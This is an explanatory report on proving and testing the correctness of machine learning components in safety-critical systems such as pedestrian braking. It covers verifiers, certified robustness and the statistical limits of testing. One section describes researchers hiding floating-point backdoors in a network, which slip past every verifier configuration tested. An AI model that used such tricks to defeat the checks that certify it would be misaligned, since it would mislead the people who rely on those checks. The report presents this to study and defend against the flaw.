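# Guaranteeing correct and predictable machine learning outputs in critical applications

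## What would it mean to guarantee a model's output?

In machine learning (ML), engineers make software from data rather than writing out the steps from an input to an answer. They collect examples, often inputs paired with the right answers, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers fit the examples. Engineers now build such models into cars, aircraft electronics, medical imaging and traffic control. These systems are safety-critical, meaning their failure can injure people or damage property or the environment, and expectations of them are high. A person who took a commercial jet every day would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident, according to the 2022 accident figures in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

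In this report, a guarantee is a claim about a model's outputs, together with the assumptions under which the claim holds. The ML component is the part of a larger system that gets its behavior from training data. The rest may include ordinary software, sensors, motors and people.

One example is the pedestrian detector in a car's automatic emergency braking system, which stops or slows the car when a collision is close. Carmakers fit such systems to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. SMIRK is a research version that brakes for pedestrians. It exists only in a driving simulator, but its developers published its requirements, data and test results in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). Its radar tracks objects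 ahead. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network uses the camera image to classify it as a pedestrian or not. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible detections, such as pedestrians in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes.

### A specification made of examples

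The radar part of SMIRK is ordinary software. It divides an object's distance by its closing speed and passes the object on if the result is under four seconds. Anyone can do the same division and check whether the program got it right. Safety engineering relies heavily on such checks. Engineers write down requirements, derive the code from them, and test each piece of code against its requirement.

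Nobody can write such a rule for the detector, because nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. The National Academies write that "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples." *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have managed to specify. The gap is wide for a pedestrian detector, which is meant to recognize anyone who might step into a road but is specified only by a set of labeled images.

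SMIRK's training examples came from 4,928 simulated scenarios with eight human figures, plus 100 with objects such as cones and boxes. For any other image, engineers have to assume that an input lying between training examples should get an answer lying between theirs. This assumption often holds, but it can fail badly. The National Academies reproduce a well-known case in which a change too small for the eye to notice led AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, to label a school bus an ostrich.

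Even when the true label is known, someone has to decide which outputs count as correct. SMIRK's network draws a box around each pedestrian, and its developers counted a detection as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least half the total area the two covered. Most of the remaining false alarms in the final test were children far from the car whom the network had found but boxed too inaccurately to meet this threshold, so braking for them would have been right.

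### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Engineers who have no written rule to check each output against make other kinds of claims instead. In everyday talk, people call models "reliable" or "verified" without distinguishing between these claims. The table gives an example of each kind for a pedestrian detector. The 7% and the 100 milliseconds match SMIRK's requirements; the other numbers are invented for illustration.

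| Kind of claim | If... | ...then |
|---|---|---|
| Right for every input in a stated set | an image differs from a given photograph by at most 2% in the brightness of any pixel | the detector still finds the pedestrian |
| Right at a stated rate | people, roads and weather turn up in the same proportions as in the test data | the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m |
| A trustworthy measure of doubt | the images used to check the confidence scores resemble those met on the road | nine in ten of the frames marked "pedestrian, 90%" contain one |
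| On time | the software runs on the stated processor, with no more than the stated load | every answer arrives within 100 milliseconds |

A guarantee can cover **every input in a set**, meaning that the model's output is right for all of them without exception. Formal proof is the tool for establishing this, but it requires a mathematical description of the set. The images whose every pixel is within 2% of a given photograph have such a description, while "every rural road in daylight" does not. SMIRK's documents show how easily a claim about every input can become a claim about rates. One safety requirement is that the detector identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios", which reads like a claim about every input, but the performance requirements beneath it are an accuracy of 93% within 80 m and at most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m.

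A guarantee can limit the **rate** of wrong outputs, so that the probability of error is at most some number ε for inputs drawn at random from a given population. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports a pedestrian miss rate of 3.2% within 50 m on test images held back from development, well within the limit. A rate doesn't show which cases go wrong, and errors may be concentrated in some kinds of input. Of 1,031 test images in which something partly hid the pedestrian, the full system recognized 805, or 78%. These images made up about half a percent of the test set, so missing all of them would barely have changed the overall miss rate.

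A proof that the model is right everywhere in *S* gives a bound on its error rate only if we also know how often inputs fall outside *S*. If that probability is δ, the error rate is at most δ. Without a figure for δ, the proof implies nothing about how often the detector errs on the road. A low error rate, in turn, can't generally establish that the model is right everywhere in *S*, because the model could still always fail on some rare kind of input.

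A model's average accuracy is little help to a driver approaching one particular shape in the fog. A confidence score for that specific output would be more useful. Confidence scores are calibrated if, among all outputs given with confidence *p*, a share *p* are right. Calibration still describes a group of outputs, though a narrower group than all of them, and it isn't enough on its own. If 3% of frames contain a pedestrian, a detector that answers "3%" to every frame is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives every frame the same score. The scores also have to separate easy cases from hard ones so that the rest of the system can act on them. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) gives the example of a car that slows down and takes more pictures when its uncertainty is high.

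A model's uncertainty has two sources, which call for different remedies. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, such as a noisy sensor, careless labels, or a person half hidden by a parked van. More training images of the same sort will not remove it, although a better sensor might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, such as a costume missing from the training set, and more data can reduce it. The National Academies recommend separating the two during development. They treat a classifier's ordinary output probabilities as estimates of aleatoric uncertainty and use other methods to estimate epistemic uncertainty, such as comparing several separately trained models. A high probability from a single model is therefore weak evidence that the input resembles the training data.

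A guarantee has to cover timing, because a correct answer that arrives too late to brake is useless. SMIRK's detector has to handle ten frames a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each. A car at 70 km/h covers almost two meters in that time. In system tests, the median time was 22.0 milliseconds and the longest was 51.6. This is good evidence for that simulator and computer, but 51.6 milliseconds is not an upper bound, because a hotter chip or a second program on the same processor could make processing slower.

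### The conditions behind the claim

The assumptions in the "if" column deserve at least as much attention as the guarantees in the "then" column. The National Academies say that statistical guarantees bounding a model's errors exist, "but they make assumptions that are violated in practice."

Engineers try to keep the assumptions true by fixing an operating domain, the conditions in which they intend the system to work. SMIRK's is narrow: a single-lane country road with clear markings, dry daytime weather with the sun overhead, clean sensors, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Its developers chose ideal conditions so that they could finish the safety argument. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, told Frueh that safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a given level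 of safety, while ML researchers aim for models that work everywhere. But a car restricted to clear weather needs some way to recognize fog, and if it uses a trained model for this, that model makes mistakes too.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it meets in use. If the operating domain is divided into conditions, and condition *k* has a share *w*ₖ of the inputs and an error rate *e*ₖ, the overall error rate is the weighted sum Σ *w*ₖ*e*ₖ. For example, if a detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 20% by night, a test with 5% night images gives an error rate of about 1.5%. If a delivery company uses the same model and does half its driving at night, the error rate will be about 10%.

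The National Academies distinguish three causes of distribution shift. The training data may cover parts of the operating domain poorly, it may come from a simulator that differs from the real world, or cases that were rare in training may become more common in use, as when a hospital with rural patients installs a model trained at a university clinic.

The reliability of pedestrian braking in cars on sale depends heavily on conditions. In *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), IIHS found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes among vehicles with pedestrian braking than among those without it, but no difference at night on unlit roads. In track tests by AAA, the American motoring club, the share of night-time impacts avoided rose from 0% in 2019 to 60% in 2025 (Carrier Management, 2025). In October 2026 the German motoring club ADAC tested six cars in the dark,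 and all six braked in time for an adult in an ordinary safety vest (Hesse, *ADAC-Studie*, 2026). But systems failed with reflective work clothes and children's clothing, according to ADAC's own release, *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026). The makers surely meant these cars to stop for a roadworker in reflective gear at night. Because these tests assess the whole car, they cannot show whether a camera, a radar or a trained model was at fault.

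### What the National Academies found

The National Academies committee, describing the field as of the end of 2024, found that ML components have significant error rates, partly because sensors never capture the whole scene and partly because learning from data is statistical by nature. It concluded that the components are not yet good enough for safety-critical use because they "rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events" and because nobody can promise that they will work equally well in every condition they encounter.

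Errors in rare conditions are discounted because training normally minimizes the average error over the training data, and a condition with a small weight *w*ₖ adds little to that weighted sum however large its *e*ₖ. Training will therefore give up accuracy on a rare condition to gain a little on a common one. Thomas Dietterich, another member of the committee, told Frueh that the contrast is between average-case and worst-case accuracy.

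The National Academies illustrate the size of the gap by comparing an accuracy of 97.0% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, with an error rate of one in a billion, which they call a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough, because the 97.0% comes from a 2019 paper and many wrong labels harm no one, unlike dangerous failures in operation. But even a classifier that was right 99.9% of the time would have an error rate a million times the baseline.

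The committee calls for redesigning ML components so that they keep "verified levels of accuracy throughout their entire operational domain." In practice, this means listing the scenarios that make up the domain, collecting data for each, setting an accuracy target for each according to the harm an error could do there, and testing against every target separately. In the notation above, engineers would have to show that *e*ₖ is at most ε for every *k*, whereas today they usually show it for the weighted sum. If every *e*ₖ is at most ε, then so is the weighted sum, whatever the weights, so a change in the mix of conditions alone can no longer break the guarantee.

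The guarantee can also fail if a scenario is missing from the list or if conditions change within a listed scenario. The committee concedes that cars and robots work in open worlds, where new kinds of object appear even within the operating domain. It also concedes that no one can check before deployment whether the novelties used to test a detector represent the ones to come.

### The component and the system

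All four claims in the table are about the component, but the safety of people in the road depends on the whole system. A guarantee for either the component or the system does not apply to the other.

A system is sometimes more reliable than its parts. A detector that misses 7% of pedestrians in single frames processes another frame a tenth of a second later, so it may detect a person it missed the first time. Misses are not independent, because consecutive frames show the same person in the same light. The probability of five misses in a row is therefore higher than 0.07⁵, or less than two in a million, which is what independence would give. Measuring the true probability requires tests on sequences of images.

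A choice about a component can also make sense only when the whole system is considered. On the final test data, SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images cut the false alarm rate from 0.21% to 0.015% per image but raised the miss rate for pedestrians within 50 m from 0.18% to 3.2%. Its developers accepted worse pedestrian detection because, according to their hazard analysis, a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but can do nothing about a car that brakes hard for no reason.

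A component can meet all its requirements while the system fails. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports 25 simulated encounters in which the detector detected the pedestrian at the first possible frame, yet the car hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 m ahead and ran toward a car moving at 16 m/s, which left at most 1.25 seconds to react. The car braked but still hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s.

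## Can an output be proved correct for every input in a region?

Verifying a neural network means proving a statement of the form "for every input *x* in the set *D*, the output *f*(*x*) lies in the set *P*." For an image classifier, *D* usually contains all images within a distance ε of one photograph, and *P* contains the outputs that give the photograph's label. If the statement is true, the classifier is robust around that photograph.

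A verifier is a program that tries to settle such statements, returning "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if everything it declares true is true, and as complete if it declares every true statement true. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound, and one that always returned "true" would be complete, so neither property is much use alone. Soundness matters more for safety because an unsound verifier may approve a dangerous network, whereas an incomplete one may fail to approve a good one.

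### A network small enough to check by hand

Many of the networks that verifiers handle consist of weighted sums and a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with two inputs and the output

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁).

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and safety requires *y* to be at most 1.5. We could test a million inputs without seeing *y* exceed 1.5, but infinitely many inputs would remain untested.

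Interval bound propagation sends ranges through the network instead of single inputs. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The same is true for *x*₂ − *x*₁, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is sound but too loose to prove that *y* is at most 1.5, so the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is loose because it treats the two ReLUs as if both could be 1 at once, when at most one can be positive.

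Splitting the region solves the problem. Where *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the second ReLU is zero and *y* equals *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. Where *x*₂ is larger, *y* equals *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. So 1 is the true maximum, and the safety requirement holds. Branch and bound automates this procedure. The verifier quickly computes a bound for the region, splits the region if the bound is too loose, and repeats this on each part until every part passes or time runs out.

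Linear bound propagation makes many splits unnecessary because it bounds each neuron by a linear function of the inputs rather than by two fixed numbers. For example, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2 for any *z* between −1 and 1. When we add this bound for both ReLUs, the inputs cancel and leave an upper bound of exactly 1, which proves the requirement without a split.

These bounds can still be loose. If the output is changed to ReLU(*d*) − ReLU(2*d* − 1), where *d* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, its true maximum is 0.5, at *d* = 0.5. An upper bound on this output needs a line above the first ReLU and a line below the second. The lower line can be α(2*d* − 1) for any slope α between 0 and 1. The best choice, α = 1/4, gives a bound of 0.75. Splitting the region at *d* = 0.5, where the second ReLU switches on, lowers the bound to 0.5.

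Exact solvers settle every case, given enough time. Once we fix which ReLUs are on or off, the network is a linear formula whose maximum is easy to find. With *n* undecided ReLUs there can be up to 2ⁿ such formulas, so solvers try to rule out whole groups of them at once. Szász and colleagues note that Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. This means it is as hard as a large family of problems that no known algorithm always solves quickly.

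The difficulty arises because ReLU networks can encode logical formulas. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set that Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester made by converting 100 logical formulas into networks. Each network can produce a certain output only if some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies its formula. A complete verifier for these networks therefore also determines whether each formula can be satisfied.

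Katz and colleagues tested their solver on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, use five numbers describing the aircraft to choose one of five turn advisories. Checking one of ten safety properties on one network took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools determined whether the property held for all 186 combinations of network and property, within the limit of 116 seconds each. Most of that progress depends on splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that uses linear bounds without splits, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

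### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The VNN-COMP competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2026 the organizers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The regular track had 3,373 instances, each with a network, a statement about it and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and lost 150 for a wrong result.

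The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 instances (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. It runs linear bound propagation and branch and bound on a graphics processor. The α stands for tunable slopes like the one above, and the β for the method that accounts for the splits when computing the bounds. It also won in 2025, when only seven tools competed (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Vibecheck came a close second in 2026, settling 3,108 instances with no wrong results. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

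The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Network | Statement | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for aircraft taxiing | The output stays within a band around a simple linear model | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Predictor of power flow in a grid | The prediction breaks the grid's limits by no more than a set tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | The label survives changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
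| Two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | At least one box still finds the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly one-bit weights | The label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Whether a proof succeeds depends on more than the network's size. The tool proved every statement about VGG-16 but left unsettled more than a third of the statements about the much smaller transformers. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, which makes their bounds looser. The transformer benchmark also excludes instances that simple linear bounds could prove, so these results do not show how often proofs succeed on typical images.

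The traffic-sign result is worrying. No tool proved any of the 45 statements about the three classifiers, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, even though two of the classifiers recognize over 95% of German test signs.

Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong result. Agate returned 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT returned 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. These counts include both false proofs and reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample. Only a false proof would make an unsafe network appear safe.

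False proofs are also harder to catch than false counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network on them. A verdict of "proved" comes with no such test, so the competition detects a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the benchmark's makers already know of one. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, declared all 200 transformer statements true, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove. The benchmark's makers had already removed the instances for which they could find counterexamples, so other tools had little chance of refuting ACT. Since ACT gave ten wrong results elsewhere, its verdicts are weak evidence that all 200 statements are true. Ladner and colleagues list requiring tools to output their proofs as a long-term goal.

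### Training networks for proof

Certified training makes a network easier to verify. It computes bounds on the network's outputs over a small region around each training image and penalizes the worst error those bounds allow. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained this way, using 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves will keep their label under every allowed change.

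| Data and allowed change per pixel | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
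| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

CIFAR-10 consists of tiny photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. Digital images usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so a limit of 2/255 lets each pixel value change by up to two steps. Even with changes that small, the better-certified network has a proof for only about two thirds of the images. With a limit of eight steps, about 3% of the brightness range, a network trained for the larger region classifies far fewer ordinary images correctly, and the verifier can certify only about 35% of the test set.

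The timeouts make the figures hard to compare, so it is unclear which network is more robust. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of its images. If the network were robust on all of those images, its certified accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the narrower network under the same assumption.

Another way to avoid slow verification is to limit how fast the output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant *K* if its output never changes by more than *K* times the change in its input. If a two-class network classifies *x* by the sign of *f*(*x*), its answer cannot change within a distance of |*f*(*x*)|/*K* from *x*, because *f* would have to reach zero first. Multiplying the constants of all layers gives a valid *K* for the network, but this product is often so large that the guaranteed distance is close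 to zero.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, get around this by building networks from operations with a Lipschitz constant of 1, mainly orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances exactly. Their models, with one to two billion parameters, raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models at a distance of ε = 1, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input alters each by less than one brightness step.

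### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's insides. It adds random noise to the input, runs the network on many noisy copies and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the network gives the winning label with probability *p*, this majority label cannot change within the distance

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, for example, *R* is about 0.64. If *p* is 0.5 or less, the formula certifies nothing. The certificate applies to the vote, and the underlying network may still change its answer for a tiny change in the input.

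Nobody can compute *p* exactly, so the method estimates a lower limit for it from *N* noisy runs. The limit has a chance α of being too high, so the certificate holds with probability 1 − α. With α = 0.1%, if all of 100 runs agree, we can conclude only that *p* is at least 0.933, which gives *R* = 0.75. If all of 10,000 runs agree, *R* rises to 1.60. At SMIRK's median processing time of 22 milliseconds per frame, 10,000 runs in sequence would take more than three and a half minutes.

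Choosing the noise level involves another compromise, because certifying a large radius requires strong noise, which hides detail and lowers accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses the noise separately for each image. It proves that the guarantee holds as long as the chosen level is constant throughout the certified region, and it certifies this constancy with a second round of smoothing. If the choice of noise fails with probability β and the classification with probability α, the whole certificate holds with probability at least 1 − α − β. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose by 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75 relative to earlier methods that vary the noise, but the method needs about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. On ImageNet, the gain was 17.1% at radius 1.0.

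How large a change smoothing can certify depends on how distance is measured. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 results with distance measured as the sum of all pixel changes, so a radius of 3 is enough to turn a single pixel from black to white. A 2020 method with uniform noise certified 69.8% of the test images at radius 0.5 and 29.2% at radius 3. The 2026 method certifies 86.1% and 81.0%, and is nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing. But it replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation. Unless the error of that approximation is bounded, I would not treat these certificates as equivalent to ones from sampling the network itself.

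Smoothing became popular because it works for networks too large for sound deterministic methods, which Sun and colleagues still describe as scaling poorly. The billion-parameter Lipschitz networks, published a month after their paper, weaken this case for smoothing, but they need a special architecture, while smoothing works with almost any classifier.

### Why a proof about pixels is not a proof about pedestrians

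Every image certificate so far guarantees that a label stays the same near a given input, but not that the label is right. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports figures for a Lipschitz certifier on HIGGS, a two-class task from particle physics. The method certified 82.88% of the test cases, but only 62.69% were both certified and correctly classified. It therefore proved that a wrong label was stable in about a fifth of all cases.

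For a labeled test image, a certificate shows that the network is right throughout a small region around the image. For a pedestrian detector, that region is too small to cover ordinary changes in a scene. If the same person takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than the 2/255 the region allows. Images of other people also fall outside it. Certified accuracy on a test set therefore supports only a claim about how often the network will be right on images met on the road.

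The semantic gap is the main obstacle to a proof that covers every image of a pedestrian, because it leaves *D* undefined. The set *P* is easier to define. The YOLO benchmark, for example, requires at least one box to identify the same object with enough confidence.

Some researchers define the region by changes in the scene rather than changes to pixels. The MetaRoom benchmark covers the images a camera would record as it moves or turns slightly in a room. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 instances, but the camera movements are only roughly 0.01 millimeters or 0.00025 degrees.

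Others let a second network generate the images. One benchmark joins an image generator to a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle. The inputs are the true distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, so *D* is a small box in five dimensions. In 8 of 21 instances, α,β-CROWN proved that the estimated distance stays close to the true one, and in 12 it found violations. The aircraft-taxiing benchmark also contains an image generator. Such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that these include what a real camera would record.

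Text raises a similar difficulty. The safeNLP benchmark tests small classifiers that recognize, among other things, when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and *D* is the smallest box containing the lists for several rewordings of one sentence. α,β-CROWN proved the required property for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found violations in the other 662. But a box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so users may be unable to trigger some of the violations.

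Specifications are much easier to write when the inputs are a few physical quantities. A rule for ACAS Xu can refer directly to the aircraft's state, and it covers every combination of inputs in a range, including those never flown in tests. A benchmark from the aerospace company Collins uses networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Some of its specifications require monotonicity, meaning that the estimate must move in a fixed direction when certain readings rise. Seven tools settled all 62 of the benchmark's instances, proving 45 and finding violations in 17.

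Stability also has an exact definition. To show that a controller brings a drone back to a resting position, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls with every step until the drone comes to rest. A verifier then has to prove that this quantity falls from every state in a given region. One 2026 benchmark tests this on a simplified two-dimensional quadrotor. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the benchmark's 80 statements and refuted the other 12. It checks the controller, Lyapunov function and drone together, but the drone is represented by a small neural network trained to approximate the equations of motion. The proof would apply to a real drone only with a bound on the error of that approximation.

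The operating limits of power grids are already written as equations, so a verifier can bound the worst violation over a range of electrical loads without human labels. Even so, the range of loads used in the benchmark does not exactly match physical laws, according to the benchmark paper.

### From the ideal network to the chip

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over the real numbers, but the chip that runs it uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds after each operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of operations. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, so (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. The order of a long sum depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once, which can vary with server load.

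A verifier that is sound for the ideal network can be unsound for the deployed one. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds contain the deployed network's result if the verifier follows the exact order and precision of the deployed computation. If any order is possible, the verifier's bounds for some sums don't contain the result the chip returns.

To show that the gap can matter, they hid backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits. One backdoor adds 512 ones, a large number ω and −ω. In that order, the total is 512. If ω comes first, each 1 is lost in rounding and the total is 0. The modified network gives correct labels for one total and wrong labels for the other. With another backdoor, the network's accuracy on a graphics processor was 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one at a time.

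The researchers tested ten verifier configurations, including three of β-CROWN, an earlier part of the 2026 winner. All ten missed both the backdoor that depends on 32-bit or 64-bit precision and the one based on the sum of 512 ones. None of the deployment settings they tried triggered the second backdoor, though a different order of addition would.

These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so they don't show how often certificates fail for normally trained networks. Murray looked for such failures in three normally trained image classifiers, using a certifier whose calculations were exact. False certificates existed, but only for radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii people use in practice, 0.141 to 0.3, an automated search found none among the certified test images.

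Murray then changed the digit classifier's weights to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the large numbers magnified the rounding errors, and 24 of the 9,549 certified test images now had a nearby image that the classifier labeled differently. The same change refuted 7.9% of the certificates of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The practical danger today seems to come from tampered or numerically unusual networks, but a certifier that assumes real arithmetic cannot distinguish them from normal ones.

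One response is to use fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is a whole multiple of one small unit. Sums are then exact in any order, as long as none exceeds the largest number the format can store. Rounding happens only at known places, such as after multiplications, and by a limited amount. Szász and colleagues see this as a way to make verification sound in practice. It requires quantizing the network, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits, so the verifier has to check the quantized network rather than the original. Engineers who keep floating-point arithmetic can instead use a fixed processor, fixed software and a fixed order for every sum, and give the verifier these details.

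Murray addresses this by including rounding error in the certificate. The usual Lipschitz check requires the winning class to lead every other class by more than *L*ε, where *L* limits how fast that lead can change. The new check requires a lead of more than *L*ε + *E*, where *E* bounds the effect of rounding at every input in the region. Murray wrote the theory with help from generative AI in Rocq, a program that checks each step of a proof. The certifier is Python code without such a proof. It covers only simple fully connected networks and assumes that the chip follows the standard rounding rules.

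How much the extra term lowers certified accuracy depends on the dataset and the precision of the arithmetic. With 32-bit arithmetic, certified accuracy fell from 95.40% to 95.17% on handwritten digits, but from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. Certified accuracy did not fall with 64-bit arithmetic, but with 16-bit arithmetic the certifier could not certify any inputs. Each check took at most about 16 milliseconds on a laptop, which is fast enough to run on every input.

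A more thorough approach is to verify the program that runs on the chip, including its number formats and mathematical library. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is needed, using the SoftSign function, *x*/(|*x*| + 1). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as *x* rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at *x* = 15 to about 0.93749994 at *x* = 15.000003. A proof that the ideal function is monotonic therefore does not hold for the code.

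Eight general-purpose software verifiers were tested on 912 small C programs with known right answers. The programs ranged from single functions to networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time.

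## How low an error rate can testing demonstrate?

Engineers test a system by running it on a sample of the cases it will handle, counting the failures and inferring an upper limit on the failure rate. They don't need a mathematical description of the inputs or to look inside the network. The lowest limit they can establish depends mostly on how many cases they can try.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5% for some value of *p*, a perfect record is good evidence against that value. The highest failure rate we cannot reject solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small *p* gives

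*p* ≈ ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. To show a rate of at most one failure in a billion hours, the figure used for catastrophic aircraft failures, they need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

The 95% confidence level means that a system whose failure rate is above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% probability of meeting the limit, because that probability also depends on what we knew about the system before the test.

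Each observed failure raises the limit.

| Failures in *n* trials | 95% upper limit | Trials needed to show one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 78,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 170,000 |

The team has to choose the number of trials in advance. If it extends the test after every failure until the results meet the target, a bad system gets several chances to pass by luck.

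The trials also have to be independent, which consecutive video frames are not, and they have to include each operating condition in the same proportion as in use. Demonstrating a separate error limit for each condition takes a separate set of trials for each. Testers also have to recognize every failure, which is hard when they judge outputs against human labels, because some labels may be wrong. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a flawless classifier will seem to fail about 30 times in 30,000 trials.

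### Why a billion hours is out of reach

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, examines the usual ways around this arithmetic and rejects them all. Running many copies at once still takes too long. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. Computing is far cheaper today, and a detector can process stored images faster than a camera records them, but the team still needs new, independent images and someone to check the detector's answers.

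Reliability growth models extrapolate from the bugs a team has already fixed. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six recorded stages of bug removal. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that the team would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, the last bug would take about 340,000 years to show up.

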